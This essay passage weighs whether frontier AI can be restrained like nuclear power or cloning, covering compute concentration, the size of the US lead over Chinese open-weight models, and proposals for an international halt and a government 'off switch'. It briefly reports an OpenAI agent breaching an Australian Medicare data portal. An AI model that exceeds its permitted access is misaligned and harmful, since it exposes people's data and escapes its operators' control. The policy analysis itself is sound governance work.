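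President Trump has been the most powerful opponent of restraints on AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He expected the technology to outdo the industrial revolution and refused to hold back its growth. Earlier that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked the leading countries to share information about new dangers and called for an international framework to manage them.

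Trump returned to the subject at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" the technology. In Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), the same sentence has "globalist" instead of "robust". That word would limit his objection to international rules, whereas "robust" would include American laws too. The "globalist" version is closer to the September speech. In both versions he added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

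The usual argument for this position is that any rule would help China. But the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called for keeping AI under human control and for cooperation on safety at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may not have meant it, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing down the one ahead. The United States was also trying to slow China. Days before the summit, it had issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before giving customers there access to advanced AI chips, so that Chinese companies could not use the chips remotely.

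## How AI compares with the earlier technologies

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, depends on scarce equipment, much as bombs and reactors depend on uranium. This makes it easier to restrain than most software, and it is why the United States can hope to slow China by restricting chips. But the other conditions that helped people hold back reactors, cloning and edited embryos are mostly weak or missing for AI.

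### The eight conditions applied to AI

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Carlsmith thinks this narrow supply chain gives governments significant leverage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Two governments could therefore control most of this computing power.

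However, it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is used for. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts points out that people soon notice when someone starts building a reactor, but a data centre that trains an AI may look just like one that updates a search engine. Local councils approve the building but not what the computers inside will do. A finished model is also a file, and once a developer has published its weights (its trained parameters), nobody can recall the copies.

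Companies can capture the gains from AI much more easily than those from geoengineering. They sell access to a model soon after they finish it, and more than a billion people now use AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years (Bloomberg figure, reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). Investors could lose this money, but a company with a 30-year lease on a data centre has a strong reason to oppose a halt.

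AI companies also earn money while they develop more advanced models. In the essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas observes that some abandoned technologies had a long path to an uncertain payoff, with nothing profitable to sell before then. Delay could ruin a utility because a half-built reactor earns nothing, whereas an AI company that has to delay its next model can keep selling its current one.

Today's models are an acceptable substitute for stronger ones in a lot of ordinary work. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want without building AI that outperforms humans across the board. Carlsmith expects the sacrifice to be larger. A weaker model is also less acceptable when a rival has a better one, as when a bank has to protect itself from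 thieves who use a newer model.

Many experts are alarmed about AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But AI researchers disagree about both the danger and the remedy, whereas the scientists who called for a pause in 1974 agreed on which experiments to stop. Korzekwa also doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering research would work in AI, where so many people have already invested their careers.

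Critics of AI can cite publicized accidents, but none is yet as famous as Chernobyl. In June 2026, for example, an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

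The United States has no agency whose main job is to license frontier models and that would be blamed if one did harm. The officials who delayed models in June 2026 also wanted American companies to beat Chinese ones, so they could expect blame for delay as well as for harm. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position because it had to promote the industry it regulated.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? | What could change the answer |
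|---|---|---|
| Gains thinly spread or hard to capture | No | A collapse in AI investment |
| Acceptable substitutes | Partly | Evidence that weaker models do most jobs as well |
| Few, visible sites that need permits | Partly | Training methods that need far fewer chips |
| Expert agreement | Partly | Clear evidence that AI is escaping control, or that it can't |
| Memorable accident or scandal | Partly | A disaster that kills many people |
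| Regulators blamed for harm, not delay | No | A licensing agency with no duty to promote AI |
| Weak foreign rivalry | No | An agreement with China that both sides can check |
| Development depends on deployment | No | Companies running short of money without new sales |

AI does not fully meet any of the eight conditions, whereas even recombinant DNA met two. But the list comes from cases in which restraint succeeded, so nobody knows how many conditions must be met for restraint to succeed. Whether AI meets some of them could also change quickly, particularly after a disaster.

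### How long could one country halt and stay ahead?

If the United States stopped its companies from training better models while China carried on, it would fall behind once any head start ran out. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its head start to slow down without falling behind.

Most public measures of the lead compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because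 no better open-weight model appeared.

Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368, so the 93 days do not measure how long China would need to catch up with the leader. Earlier releases allow a rough estimate. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind when they came out. Fable 5.2 appeared on 9 November, so if a Chinese model takes 64 to 130 days to match it, it will do so between mid-January and mid-March 2027. If America halted on 3 December, it would therefore lose its lead in about six weeks to three and a half months. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that a pause by America alone might gain around six months.

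Other comparisons give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking and other cybersecurity skills, and the British government's AI Security Institute did the same in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A further analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separated tests that anyone can see from tests whose questions are secret:

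| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

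Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. The gap in cybersecurity capability seems to be narrowing, since the AI Security Institute measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

All these figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the true American lead could be longer or shorter. They are also an inexact comparison of China with the United States, because Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out, further than Kimi, and a Chinese company could keep its best model to itself. The figures also do not show how fast a country could advance with nobody ahead of it.

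The figures on computing power suggest that this last question matters. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, a difference of about 2.8 halvings. If both countries used the same methods, China would need almost two years of such progress to catch up, even if American progress stopped. Yet the actual gap is a few months. Chinese developers presumably do better than this calculation implies because they learn from American models and published research, and because several American companies split their country's chips between them.

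If American companies stopped, Chinese developers might catch up within months and then advance more slowly, because they would have nobody left to learn from. The United States would quickly lose its lead, but China would not necessarily get far ahead. This is only an inference from the two sets of figures, and a government that fears its rival may not want to test it.

Even a lead of a few months can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic first released Mythos only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time an open-weight Chinese model reached comparable hacking ability about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution was useful. In June Uren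 (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued that open-weight models made concern about access to Mythos pointless. That argument holds if the aim is to keep the capability from attackers permanently, but defenders evidently made use of the delay.

### Two ways AI differs from reactors

Korzekwa notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built. If you worry about nuclear waste, you probably think two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

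Suppose 20 companies each want to build something with a 50 per cent chance of going badly wrong, and regulators stop 18 of them. If each failure does separate, limited damage, the expected number of failures falls from ten to one. But if a single failure is enough to ruin everything, the chance of ruin falls only from almost 100 per cent to 75 per cent.

Korzekwa concludes that restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would then still be inadequate. That conclusion depends on how dangerous each system is. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a ruinous failure, stopping 18 of the 20 cuts the chance of at least one such failure from 64 per cent to about 10 per cent, nearly as large a reduction as in the reactor case. Many harms from AI, such as fraud, also grow with use, so partial restraint would reduce them. Restraint that only delays the last two companies may still give researchers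 time to make those companies' systems safer.

The other difference is that keeping an AI model off the market, as in June 2026, need not slow development, whereas holding back orders for reactors also held back the technology. Scher and colleagues note that some technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code, so an unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one.

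Korzekwa is unsure how much limits on deployment would hinder dangerous AI. It's hard to say where testing ends and deployment begins, and selling safe systems might give developers enough experience to build unsafe ones.

### What people conclude from past restraint

Grace thinks the history shows that slowing down a technology is ordinary. She also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose, and that an AI system likely to destroy its makers would be worth no more to them than a useless machine. She criticises treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

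Aguirre lists human cloning, germline engineering and advanced biological weapons among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. He thinks we should make the same choice about superhuman general-purpose AI, starting with hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model.

The record supports Grace's argument better than Aguirre's. Few people wanted cloning, germline editing has been unsafe so far, and the Soviet Union went on making biological weapons in secret. In none of these cases did a country give up a technology that already earned large profits while a rival kept working on it. Nuclear power, which is on Grace's list, comes closer because utilities had ordered dozens of reactors, but no rival could use its reactors against the United States.

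Maas and Korzekwa take only partial lessons from the past. Maas doesn't think history offers a reliable path to restraining AI, but wants restraint as a backup in case nobody can make AI safe. He suggests looking beyond bans, for example at where governments and companies invest in hardware. Early funding for other approaches may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades. Korzekwa expects the lesson about the power of social norms to apply best to AI. He thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in violation of regulations as equivalent to building an unauthorised nuclear reactor. How far the other lessons of nuclear power apply will depend on whether powerful AI still needs large facilities and equipment that officials can track.

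Others hold that restraint lets rivals take the lead. In the writer Scott Alexander's version of this objection, as Grace summarises it, a campaign against AI would mostly slow the United States, and within it the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. The concern about companies is strongest when restraint is voluntary. A law that binds every company in a country removes that concern, but not the problem of foreign rivals.

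Some people would respond to that problem by winning the AI race first and restraining AI afterwards. Carlsmith describes a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that support it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed something similar. The plan needs a lead big enough to turn into military superiority, and a few months would probably not be enough. It would also give one group of countries great power over the rest.

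### Carlsmith on domestic and international rules

Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries, though fairly pessimistic about both. He imagines a domestic system in which an AI company would have to show a neutral regulator that its next model was safe before going ahead. The regulator would keep the company's secrets and build no AI itself, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Competing companies could stay separate, so this restraint would not concentrate control of AI in one place.

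A neutral regulator is much harder to find for two hostile countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, international inspectors might have to study the methods behind it, and some inspectors might pass those methods on to China, which could use them in a secret project. Each approval could therefore make the agreement harder to keep. The countries could avoid this by sharing all their methods or by merging their projects, but sharing would end the leader's advantage and merging would concentrate power.

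Secret work on better algorithms would be even harder to detect, because a small team is much easier to hide than a data centre. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such teams would itself be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition that controlled chips could prevent anyone, for at least a few years, from building AI that might end the world, but he has serious doubts about a pause lasting decades.

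Carlsmith also considers what would be lost during a pause, even one that worked perfectly. Safe superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and might greatly extend people's lives. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year, and the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 per cent a year. On these numbers, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to future generations. He thinks the first few years would easily pass this test. Later years may reduce the risk by much less, so the test counts against waiting for near-certain proof of safety.

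### The nuclear analogy and plans for an international halt

Much of the writing on how to control AI internationally draws on the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. They cover the technology's early years, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic safety rules, which look at regulators of nuclear power and other risky industries, are the most optimistic.

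Researchers in the review rarely equate AI with nuclear weapons. Most reject the term "arms race" for the competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. They also point out that AI is software, that private companies dominate it, and that no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz still finds the nuclear analogy useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence and warnings about policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

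Hatz is right that comparing quite different things can be useful. But Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not discuss a nuclear case in enough depth, so it probably underrepresents people who think the nuclear analogy is useless. The analogy can make radical ideas easier to discuss, but that is a weak reason to use it, since it can do this for bad ideas as well as good ones.

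In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a freeze on AI the same way if it left American companies ahead. But a plan that gave up the American lead would struggle to win support in Washington.

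Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose the second option. They drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt until superintelligence could be built safely, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

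To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore break the rules on approval fairly easily, but not train a very large model.

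Better methods would gradually weaken a fixed limit on training computation. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10²⁴ does today, which is about twice what DeepSeek used. To hold capability steady over those two years, governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which Carlsmith thinks is the hardest part to check.

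Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, delay benefits, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They still prefer it because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent could accept their reasoning but reject the treaty.

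Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a halt with three alternatives: a national American project, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as low only under a halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and their institute campaigns for a halt. They also made a more modest proposal, that governments first build an "off switch". This would consist of the laws, inspectors and chip monitoring that governments would need to stop AI development if they decided to. They could start on this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, although the United States and China would have to let each other inspect their data centres long before either had promised to stop.
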